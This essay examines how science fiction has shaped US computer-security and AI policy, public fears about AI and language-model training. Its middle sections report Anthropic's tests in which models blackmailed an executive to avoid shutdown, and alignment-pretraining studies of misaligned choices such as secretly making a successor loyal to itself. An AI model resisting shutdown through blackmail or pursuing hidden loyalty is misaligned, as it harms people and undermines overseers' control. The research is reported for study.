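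A file released by the CIA shows an early stage of this work. It contains a draft directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. By then a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after the screening, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither document mentions the film or Reagan's question. But the note warns the CIA's deputy director that the new draft covers computers as well as telecommunications, which greatly widens its scope.

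If the film affected the directive, it probably did so by prompting this extension to computers. But officials had other reasons to make the change. The signed directive points out that computers and telecommunications were merging, which was happening regardless of the film. In 1983, adolescents known as the 414 Gang had also broken into the computer system of a New York cancer hospital. The NSA had its own ambitions too. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy organisation EPIC, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official says that the agency "engineered" NSDD-145 through the Reagan administration.

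Kaplan's account and the memo can both be right. An agency that wanted control of computer security would have welcomed a president's questions about it. Most likely, *WarGames* brought the subject to the president's attention, and people who already knew what they wanted then wrote the policy.

Some of that knowledge had gone into the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with certain skills could break into a computer network and take secret files. He had also helped to design the software for NORAD's computer. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left one open so they could work from home at weekends. His warning had little effect on the government for 16 years, until the film brought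 the danger to Reagan's attention. In an interview with MEL Magazine, the social scientist David Kirby calls this the "WarGames effect", in which experts who advise film-makers get an audience for a danger that officials have ignored.

### What became of the directive

NSDD-145 directs the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the private sector, and the NSA's powers of inspection under it apply only to government systems. Kaplan describes the directive more broadly, writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens.

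Critics still had good reason to worry, because nobody had clearly defined "sensitive" information. In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a second directive that created a category of sensitive but unclassified information. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on a bill to limit the NSA's role, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), records the fear that officials could apply this category to private contractors and restrict what the contractors released. Jack Brooks, the Texas congressman who led the opposition, told the committee that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Poindexter's successor withdrew the directive in March 1987 after negotiating with Congress.

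The *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988, gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for unclassified civilian systems, with the NSA as a technical adviser. NSDD-145 lasted until July 1990, when the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990) replaced it. The NSA's director kept his role, but only for systems that dealt with classified information, intelligence or military operations. The 1984 committee had 22 voting members, and Latham testified to Congress as its chairman, so MEL Magazine is wrong to say that privacy concerns prevented it from forming.

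*WarGames* had a second, more lasting effect on criminal law. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says that members of Congress watched clips from the film at committee hearings, where someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime in October 1984 and expanded it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal statute on hacking. However, the film may have directed attention to the wrong culprit. The American Bar Association and a government inspector told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the people who abused computers were often insiders with permission to use them. Government auditors surveyed 25 federal systems in 1985 and found all of them vulnerable, in some cases because staff didn't regularly change the passwords.

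These measures addressed only one of the two problems in *WarGames*. The boy breaks into the computer, but the world is in danger mainly because officials have replaced the launch officers with a machine. NSDD-145 is about keeping intruders out and does not address how much authority a computer should have.

General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD and met the writers while they were researching the script, did care about that half. Lasker remembers him complaining that the Pentagon was always trying to get humans out of the loop to speed things up. But Hartinger held this view before the film was made. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims that after Reagan saw *WarGames*, the Americans and the Russians both took weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. He offers no evidence, and Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons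 or the Soviet Union. Weinberg was a loyal aide and may be protecting Reagan's reputation, but he accepts that the president went on thinking about *WarGames*.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. That morning, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that he had relaxed one weekend by watching *Dead Reckoning Part One* with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden wasn't already worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

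Reed was joking about a president who was already worried. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, but Reed had not said so in the remark it quoted as evidence.

The dates don't support the stronger version. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, reports that he listed AI among the administration's technology policy problems in early 2021. The White House published a set of principles called the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. In spring 2023 Reed met experts who warned him that software could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech, and in May the White House called in the heads of four AI companies. The film opened that July, the same month the companies announced voluntary safety commitments.

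Most of the order has little to do with a rogue machine. It required the leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and it told officials to write safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated material. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labels to the fake pictures and cloned voices his staff had shown him. The Entity also clones a voice, but Reed was already very worried about voice cloning before the film came out.

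One passage in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) resembles the plot of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. The order's definition of the most powerful models includes models that could escape human control through deception. AI safety researchers had been warning about this for years, however, so the idea need not have come from the film.

Historians can check that Reagan asked a question, a general looked into it and officials started work on a policy. Nobody has reported anything that Biden asked for or changed because of the film, and the order would almost certainly have been much the same without the film. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

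### An experiment on killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested how films affect public opinion in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. They asked Americans about their experience of films with frightening, armed AI, and had a randomly chosen group think about popular culture before answering questions about the weapons.

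People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The reminder had no statistically significant effect overall, but it strengthened this link among people who consumed a lot of science fiction.

Only the reminder was assigned at random. Respondents chose which films to watch, so the link between viewing and opposition may have another cause, such as a general interest in war or politics. The finding about heavy consumers is better evidence of influence, though it comes from a subgroup, where chance results are more common. Together, the results suggest that a campaigner who puts the Terminator on a poster will mostly affect people who already know the films well. Years of watching might still change opinions in ways a single survey can't detect.

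### Blackmail in invented workplaces

Most of the text a language model learns from is used in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. That writing includes novels, scripts and plot summaries about computers like HAL, and a lot of discussion of them. The developer then trains the model further to be a helpful and safe assistant. If this later training doesn't cover some situation, the model may act on what it learned in pretraining.

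In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests of 16 models from several companies. The researchers gave each model a job in an invented company and access to its email. In the best-known test, the model read that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from different companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

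Some of the models gave reasons that resembled HAL's in *2001*. One, instructed to serve American interests, reasoned that being shut down would permanently end its ability to do so. HAL similarly cites the mission when he refuses to open the pod bay doors for Bowman. The model also described blackmail as "an ethical gray area". The blackmail has a precedent in *Tron*, where the Master Control Program threatens to expose an executive's theft.

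Nobody was in danger, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on scheming by AI models more generally. It compares this research with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects. The comparison is fair to many of the news stories about the blackmail but less so to the tests, which involved many runs under varied conditions.

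One of those variations seems to count against the idea that the models were acting out a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it had been playing a villain because it saw the situation as fiction, the reverse might seem more likely. The result doesn't rule the idea out, though, because a model can continue a familiar plot without labelling it as a story, and treating a situation as a test is different from treating it as fiction.

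### Anthropic's explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gave Anthropic's account of the cause. The researchers had considered three possibilities: that later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from training on unrelated tasks, or that gaps in the safety training had left the model to fall back on pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the tests the models were using tools to act on their own.

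Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by falling back on its expectations of how an AI character would behave. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction, much of which shows AIs behaving worse than Anthropic would like.

They support this with a test in which a model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude, while the model kept older expectations of other AI characters. But the test doesn't show where those expectations came from. News reports, online arguments and the writings of AI safety researchers also describe machines that resist being shut down. The plot about Kyle also resembles stories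 about people at least as much as stories about AI. Many crime novels could feature an employee who is about to lose his job and finds out about his boss's affair, so a model could learn what happens next from fiction that doesn't involve computers.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations. They used a model to write documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its reasons and state of mind, and none were about blackmail. The researchers trained a model on this material before giving it the usual chat training. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

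The stories seem to have had their own effect. When the researchers added about 12,000 of them to the other documents, blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through further safety training. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters. They worked hard to show characters with good "mental health", but they admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

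A successful remedy doesn't establish the cause of a problem, especially when other remedies work too. The same researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The chats contained no stories about AIs, yet the average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The starting models and the tests differed, so this doesn't prove that advice works better than stories. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training also helped, even when the tools were of no use for the task. One would expect these results if the main problem was a gap in the training that almost any relevant material could help to fill.

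Anthropic mostly blamed its own training, rather than Hollywood films, for its models' blackmail in tests. It has used improved training for Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 had a blackmail rate of zero. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result comes from their current tests and doesn't guarantee that the model is safe in every situation.

### Changing what a model reads

Anthropic started with models already trained on internet text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead varied the initial training text. They built small language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, including unflattering mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which removed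 about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two more versions were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's makers intended. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any further training.

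| What the model read | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 per cent to 9 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had written the extra documents around the scenarios they used in the test. The textbook column is better evidence, because the rate fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent even though they wrote no documents for those scenarios.

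Adding examples of AIs behaving well worked much better than removing examples of AIs behaving badly. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without examples of an AI facing a serious temptation doesn't learn how to resist one, whereas many of the documents they added show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. If they are right, a company would do better to add stories in which a computer like HAL obeys its crew than to delete every story about HAL.

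Much of the difference remained after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model pretrained only on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after the same later training. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. More of the harm remained when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

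The test was also much easier than a real job, since the models only picked one of two answers and never had to plan or use a tool. The models were far smaller than those that companies sell. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version, and they didn't use some of the later training methods now standard at the large companies. The extra documents lowered the models' scores on seven standard tests by an average of two to four percentage points.

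### Do the stories have to be stories?

Tice and colleagues separately tried training on two sets of stories, but both did much less to reduce misaligned choices than the documents written around high-stakes scenarios. One set consisted of public-domain classics rewritten to include a virtuous machine, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other followed a good character with an invented name who acted on a list of principles in many different settings.

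Anthropic's stories did help, so the two results seem to conflict, but several differences between the studies could explain this. Anthropic used larger models and combined its stories with documents about the constitution. Its stories also explained why the AI acted as it did. In Tice and colleagues' stories, the AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was about scenery and plot. Their other documents were more like short articles about how AIs behave, and were closer to the test questions. Novels may be an inefficient way to teach a model anything in particular, whether they are frightening or reassuring.

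Neither team tested the effect of science fiction directly. That would require removing novels, film scripts and other fiction about machines from the training text and leaving everything else. Tice and colleagues' filter also removed news about AI and safety researchers' essays on machines that deceive their makers, so their 14-point improvement doesn't show which of these did the harm. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours to train on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a large AI company could easily afford to train another pair, one with science fiction and one without. If the model trained without science fiction made equally bad choices, the safety researchers' warnings would be among the next documents to test.

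## What the stories show about public concern

Researchers can't compare the public with a population that has no exposure to science fiction, because even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it. They have instead counted fictional machines, searched old newspapers and asked people about their worries. Their results only partly support the claim that the stories reveal what the public fears. Many people worry that computers will become too powerful, but slightly more worry that machines will replace them. People who watch a lot of science fiction are also not consistently more frightened than people who don't.

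### Counting fictional machines

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear they will lose their identity. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires, but fear they will then have no use for each other. They hope for power over others, but fear the machines providing it will turn on them.

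Cave and Dihal think control connects each hope to the corresponding fear. *Colossus* shows this most plainly. The American government wants a weapon to dominate its enemies, but the weapon ends up dominating everybody, including the government. Forster's characters don't have to work, and machines satisfy their desires, but they end up unable to look after themselves and unwilling to touch each other.

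The scheme has no obvious place for Walter Child, the man in "Computers Don't Argue" whose book bill leads to a death sentence. The records about him are wrong and he can't get anyone to look at them, but no machine has turned on him or made him redundant. The secret order in *Alien* has no place in the scheme either. Both would fit a fifth pair that set the hope of knowing everything, which Leinster's logics fulfil for a weekend, against the fear of being deceived or kept ignorant. Cave and Dihal were classifying hopes and fears rather than measuring how often each one appears, so the lack of such a pair doesn't show that writers neglect the subject.

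In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) studied 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019, which they collected with the help of six Japanese critics and one writer. They scored each AI on qualities such as consciousness, language and connection to a network, and used a statistical method to group those with similar scores. The largest group, with 46 members, consisted of humanlike characters such as Astro Boy. Another 26, including HAL, were "buddies", which work alongside people and often take the form of a vehicle. A further 18 were inflexible machines with little intelligence. The remaining 25, including Skynet, were infrastructure, and their most common job was managing facilities.

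Infrastructure makes up a growing share of the collection, with 14 of the 74 machines from 1946 to 1995 and 11 of the 29 from later years. (The paper's text and table give different totals for these periods, but the share rises on either set of figures.) The infrastructure machines, which include Skynet, averaged 0.82 out of 1 for friendliness. This was almost the same as the humanlike characters and well above HAL's group, at 0.56, though the differences were not statistically significant.

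Osawa and colleagues found no infrastructure AI from before 1970, and suggest that writers imagined such systems only once computers and telecommunications had developed. But Leinster's tank handled a whole society's calls and business records in a 1946 story, and Asimov's Multivac managed the economy in one from 1958. Either the experts left these machines out or the scoring put them in another group.

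The experts were also told to choose the original when several machines were alike. This adds variety, but fifty imitations of HAL would count as one, so the collection can't show how often writers used a plot. No one scored whether a machine hides information, locks out its operators or has an off switch. The nearest measure was independence from humans, on which all four groups scored between 0.87 and 0.95. So it is still only an impression that fictional computers lock people out more often than they keep them ignorant.

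### Lost control in the newspaper

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or concerns from a list. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

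The rise started from a low base. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and they counted a mention if one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs weren't about that concern. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period.

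The definition described humans losing control of powerful AI systems and gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. A worker with those examples in mind would probably mark an article about machines that might rebel, but might pass over one about a welfare office that couldn't explain its computer's decisions. To some extent, then, the study measured how often the newspaper discussed the kind of danger that films show.

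The association between AI and science fiction in the *Times* was strongest in the early 1990s, and *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's social effects, suggests that *Terminator 2* was the reason. Fear of losing control became common much later, which counts against the idea that the film frightened the public and the newspaper recorded the result. A 2009 article quoted by Fast and Horvitz reports that computer scientists, worried by progress in their own field, were debating whether to limit research on systems that carried "a growing share of society's workload".

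A newspaper may not reflect its readers' concerns, let alone the country's. Fast and Horvitz therefore trained a program to recognise fear of losing control and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. This supports the newspaper finding, but Reddit users also discuss what they read in newspapers, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### What people say when asked

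Cave, Coughlan and Dihal turned the four hopes and four fears into survey statements for their 2019 study, *Scary Robots*. They surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. Respondents who had heard of AI said which statements they had come across, how they felt about each one on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "likely" means 8 to 10 on a similar scale for likelihood.

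| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines, and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Cater to people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
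| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Let people live for ever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |

The statement closest to a takeover plot, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", worried 45 per cent of respondents, so the fear in *Colossus* extends beyond film-makers. But the statement leaves out what the computers would do with their power, and only 20 to 23 per cent of respondents, depending on age group, expected to feel the effects in their lifetime.

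Answers to the first statement in the table may reflect worries other than Forster's fear of dependence, because the statement also mentions jobs, relationships and socialising. Someone who expected to lose a warehouse job would have given the same answer as someone who worried that nobody could repair the Machine. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that this statement overlapped in wording with the one about preferring AI to human company. None of the eight statements concerns secrecy or unexplained decisions, so the survey can't show how many people fear them.

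The respondents' feelings about their own influence may be more revealing. Most of them (61.8 per cent) disagreed that they felt "able to influence how Artificial Intelligence (AI) develops in the future". Some thought nobody could stop the technology ("that shit's out of the bottle now"), and others thought nobody would consult them ("Politicians and business never listen"). These people feel they have already lost control to companies and governments rather than to a machine, which fits the reading of *2001* and *Alien* in which the computer stands for its owner. However, the question was about AI's future in general, and many people would probably say they can't influence the future of aviation or banking either.

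Few people brought up fiction on their own. When Cave and colleagues asked respondents to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people referred to fiction. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants to be loved, came up six times and *The Terminator* twice.

Robots may also explain an odd result from an earlier survey, which the Royal Society commissioned. Rodriguez (2017), in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, reports that people in Britain were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This suggests that people worry most about machines that could physically hurt them. A program that predicts crime has no body that could injure someone, but it can still do a great deal of harm, as the arrests in Asimov's "All the Troubles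 of the World" show.

People also can't worry about a computer's decision if they don't know that a computer made it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes an American survey in which most respondents knew that virtual assistants and driverless cars use AI, but did not believe that Google's search engine or Netflix's recommendations do. Respondents also thought that AI bias in criminal justice was unlikely to be a problem within ten years, though it already was one. A poll may therefore find little fear of unexplained AI decisions among the people with most reason to fear them, such as bank customers who don't know that a program refused their loans.

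*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of attitudes to AI among 10,005 people in eight countries. Respondents commonly expected benefits for healthcare and worried about privacy and jobs. The most common view was that AI's overall effect could be good or bad, depending on what happens, which is more cautious than the plot of almost any film about AI. The survey used online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria represent city dwellers better than the rest of the population.

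The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises existing research for treating AI as a single thing rather than looking at particular uses. This applies to most of the surveys above. Someone might welcome a program that reads X-rays and object to one that controls the electricity grid, and a question about "AI" would average the two opinions. To test whether the public shares the fears in these stories, a pollster would have to ask separately about AI that runs power, transport or defence, about decisions that nobody explains, and about systems that people can't switch off. Cave et al. and Kelley et al. also collected their answers before ChatGPT appeared, and NatCen (2025) points out that people have since been dealing with AI directly.

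### Do science fiction viewers think differently?

If the stories create fear, people who watch more of them should be more afraid. Pintér describes one survey that found this. In 2015, Liang and Lee asked 1,541 American adults how often they watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. Frequent viewers were moderately more afraid, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and education.

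Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked whether people supported developing AI, paying for research with public money and banning AI altogether. How much science fiction people watched did not predict their answers in March or any change in them by the autumn.

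These results may not conflict. Liang and Lee asked about fear, whereas Brewer and colleagues asked about policy, and a person can be nervous about AI and still want the government to fund research on it. Brewer and colleagues also counted all science fiction together, including stories with helpful machines such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*. They therefore did not distinguish people who mostly watch *Star Trek* from people who mostly watch the *Terminator* films.

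Brewer and colleagues found some differences among viewers. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent science fiction viewers were more favourable to AI than non-viewers, scoring 2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among frequent viewers, those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues were less favourable than those who never did, scoring 1.77 against 2.65. Perhaps the news, which was mostly positive about AI, made the frightening films seem exaggerated, while people talked mostly about the most alarming plots, but this is a guess because nobody recorded the conversations. All such combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes.

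Few people in the same survey thought first of a takeover. When Brewer and colleagues asked what came to mind first about AI, 554 people mentioned robots and 203 mentioned science fiction, including 35 who named *The Terminator* or Skynet and 10 who named HAL or *2001*. Only 56, about 3 per cent, mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. Another 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned lost jobs. Most answers were very short, however, and a person who wrote "robots" may well have been thinking of a frightening one.

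In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans about whether films, television programmes and video games portray AI realistically. People who thought so were more likely to see AI as a possible romantic partner or a cause of the apocalypse than as something that would take jobs or carry out surveillance. This doesn't show that films gave them these views, because a person who already expected an apocalypse would probably call *The Terminator* realistic.

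The same problem affects every study that compares viewers with non-viewers, including Young and Carpenter's on killer robots. Brewer and colleagues reduced it by measuring how the same people's views changed, but they couldn't remove it, as an experiment can. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people different pictures and texts about AI. Those who saw menacing machines such as Skynet with a text about technology out of control were the least supportive of AI, and those who saw friendly robots with a text about progress were the most supportive. The pictures and texts caused this difference, but the researchers measured it straight away, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would last. Pintér found few experiments in his review, and no studies that followed people over a long period.

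Comparing countries might help, because people in different countries grow up with different stories. Pintér cites research on how newspapers covered AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Chinese newspapers treated it as less of a threat than American ones did, and the researchers thought one reason might be that China has no tradition of apocalyptic AI stories. But Chinese and American newspapers differ in many other ways, including who controls them.

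Interviews can show how people use the stories when they think. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Half of the interviews took place before ChatGPT and half in 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and asked separately what the student really expected. (Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review, which provided the background for this study.)

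Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. One described the bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. The good futures that students described were much vaguer and mostly consisted of better healthcare and robots that do the washing-up.

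Yet most students did not expect the bad futures to happen. They thought that the films exaggerated real problems, and they placed the most extreme outcomes one or two hundred years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. The students in the later interviews relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether AI makes fair decisions, apparently because they had used the technology themselves.

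These students were a small group of young, educated people, and a request for a very negative future was likely to prompt film plots. But the study shows a weakness in treating the stories as evidence of fear. A student may mention *The Matrix* only because it is the quickest way to describe a disaster to a stranger. A researcher who treated film references as signs of fear would find it in nearly all of these interviews, and would be wrong about many of them.

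### A real override: the Boeing 737 MAX

Stories could also be useful as warnings, whatever the public feels about them. One way to judge this is to compare them with a real case in which software overrode its operators.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the new engines' size and position tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

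On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down. The captain used the switches on his control column to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The night before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail, without knowing what was making it run.

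Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and it did not return to service in the United States for more than a year and a half.

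MCAS repeatedly overrode the pilots, but it did not lock them out, because they could cut off its motor. The first crew to crash did not know that the software existed, so they had little chance of working out why the aircraft was fighting them. The second crew found that switching the motor off took away something they needed. Boeing had a commercial reason for saying so little. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and regulators might have demanded that training if they had understood the new system. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.)

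*Alien* resembles this case in one respect, since a company keeps its crew ignorant of something that may kill them. But that company has decided its crew is expendable, whereas Boeing had nothing to gain from a crash. The motive in Clarke's novel *2001* is closer to Boeing's. The mission's planners have reasons for secrecy that seem sensible to them, and they don't foresee how the secrecy will affect the crew and computer that have to work together.

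"Computers Don't Argue" is the best guide to the technical fault. Each office in Dickson's story acts on what the previous one sends, just as MCAS moved the tail in response to a reading from one sensor. Neither could detect that the information made no sense. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the submarine crew also act on a false reading, but an enemy has deliberately supplied it, so an investigator guided by the film would look for the wrong cause.

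*The Terminator* and *Colossus* are even more misleading. An engineer who had learned about dangerous software from them would ask whether MCAS might develop aims of its own, which it could not. The useful questions were what it would do if its sensor failed and whether a pilot would recognise what was happening. The films also suggest that the safest remedy is to get rid of the machine. Boeing kept MCAS but made it compare two sensors, limited how often and how strongly it could act, and told pilots how it works. Comparing two sensors is similar to the remedy Strategic Air Command adopted after the false alarms of 1980.

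One case can't show that most failures will look like those of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS followed simple, fixed rules, so its faults are a poor guide to how a system that can make plans might fail. Someone who had seen *2001* would have been better prepared for the blackmail in Anthropic's tests than someone who had read only accident reports.

### Do takeover plots distract from present harms?

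Some researchers object that stories about rebellious machines draw attention away from the harm that computers already do. Vicsek and Pinter found some support for this. The students in their study could describe a machine uprising in detail, but placed it too far in the future to require action now. Biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs are closer, but no famous film helps people picture them.

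The experts Chubb, Reed and Cowling consulted for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the public probably associated AI with a robot uprising. Most of them considered an uprising unlikely, and they described existing AI as "narrow" and nowhere near exceeding human intelligence.

The objection holds only if worrying about a takeover makes people less concerned about other dangers. The surveys don't show this clearly. In Britain, more people had heard of the idea that AI might replace them than the idea that it might become more powerful than them, and more were concerned about being replaced. In the American survey by Brewer and colleagues, surveillance and lost jobs together came to mind more often than a takeover did. Nader and colleagues' finding fits the objection better, because people who thought fiction was realistic tended to worry about an apocalypse rather than jobs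 and surveillance. But none of these researchers tested whether people who hear less about takeovers pay more attention to other dangers. The Budapest students became concerned with present problems once they had used AI, although the films were still just as famous.

Pintér summarises a sharper reply from the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and argued in 2010 that science fiction gives experts an alibi. When members of the public worry about a technology, experts can blame films and avoid discussing the concern. Her earlier research with Emma Hughes found that people in British discussion groups often mentioned science fiction as a joke or a comparison and seldom treated it as a source of facts, so an expert who heard only the film title would have missed their point.

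Vicsek and Pinter also observe that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests resembles the plot of *Tron*, which may lead people to dismiss it, but the resemblance is no reason to doubt that the models wrote the threats. The experts' description of AI as narrow quickly became outdated, so calling a danger science fiction is a weaker argument now than when they gave their opinions.

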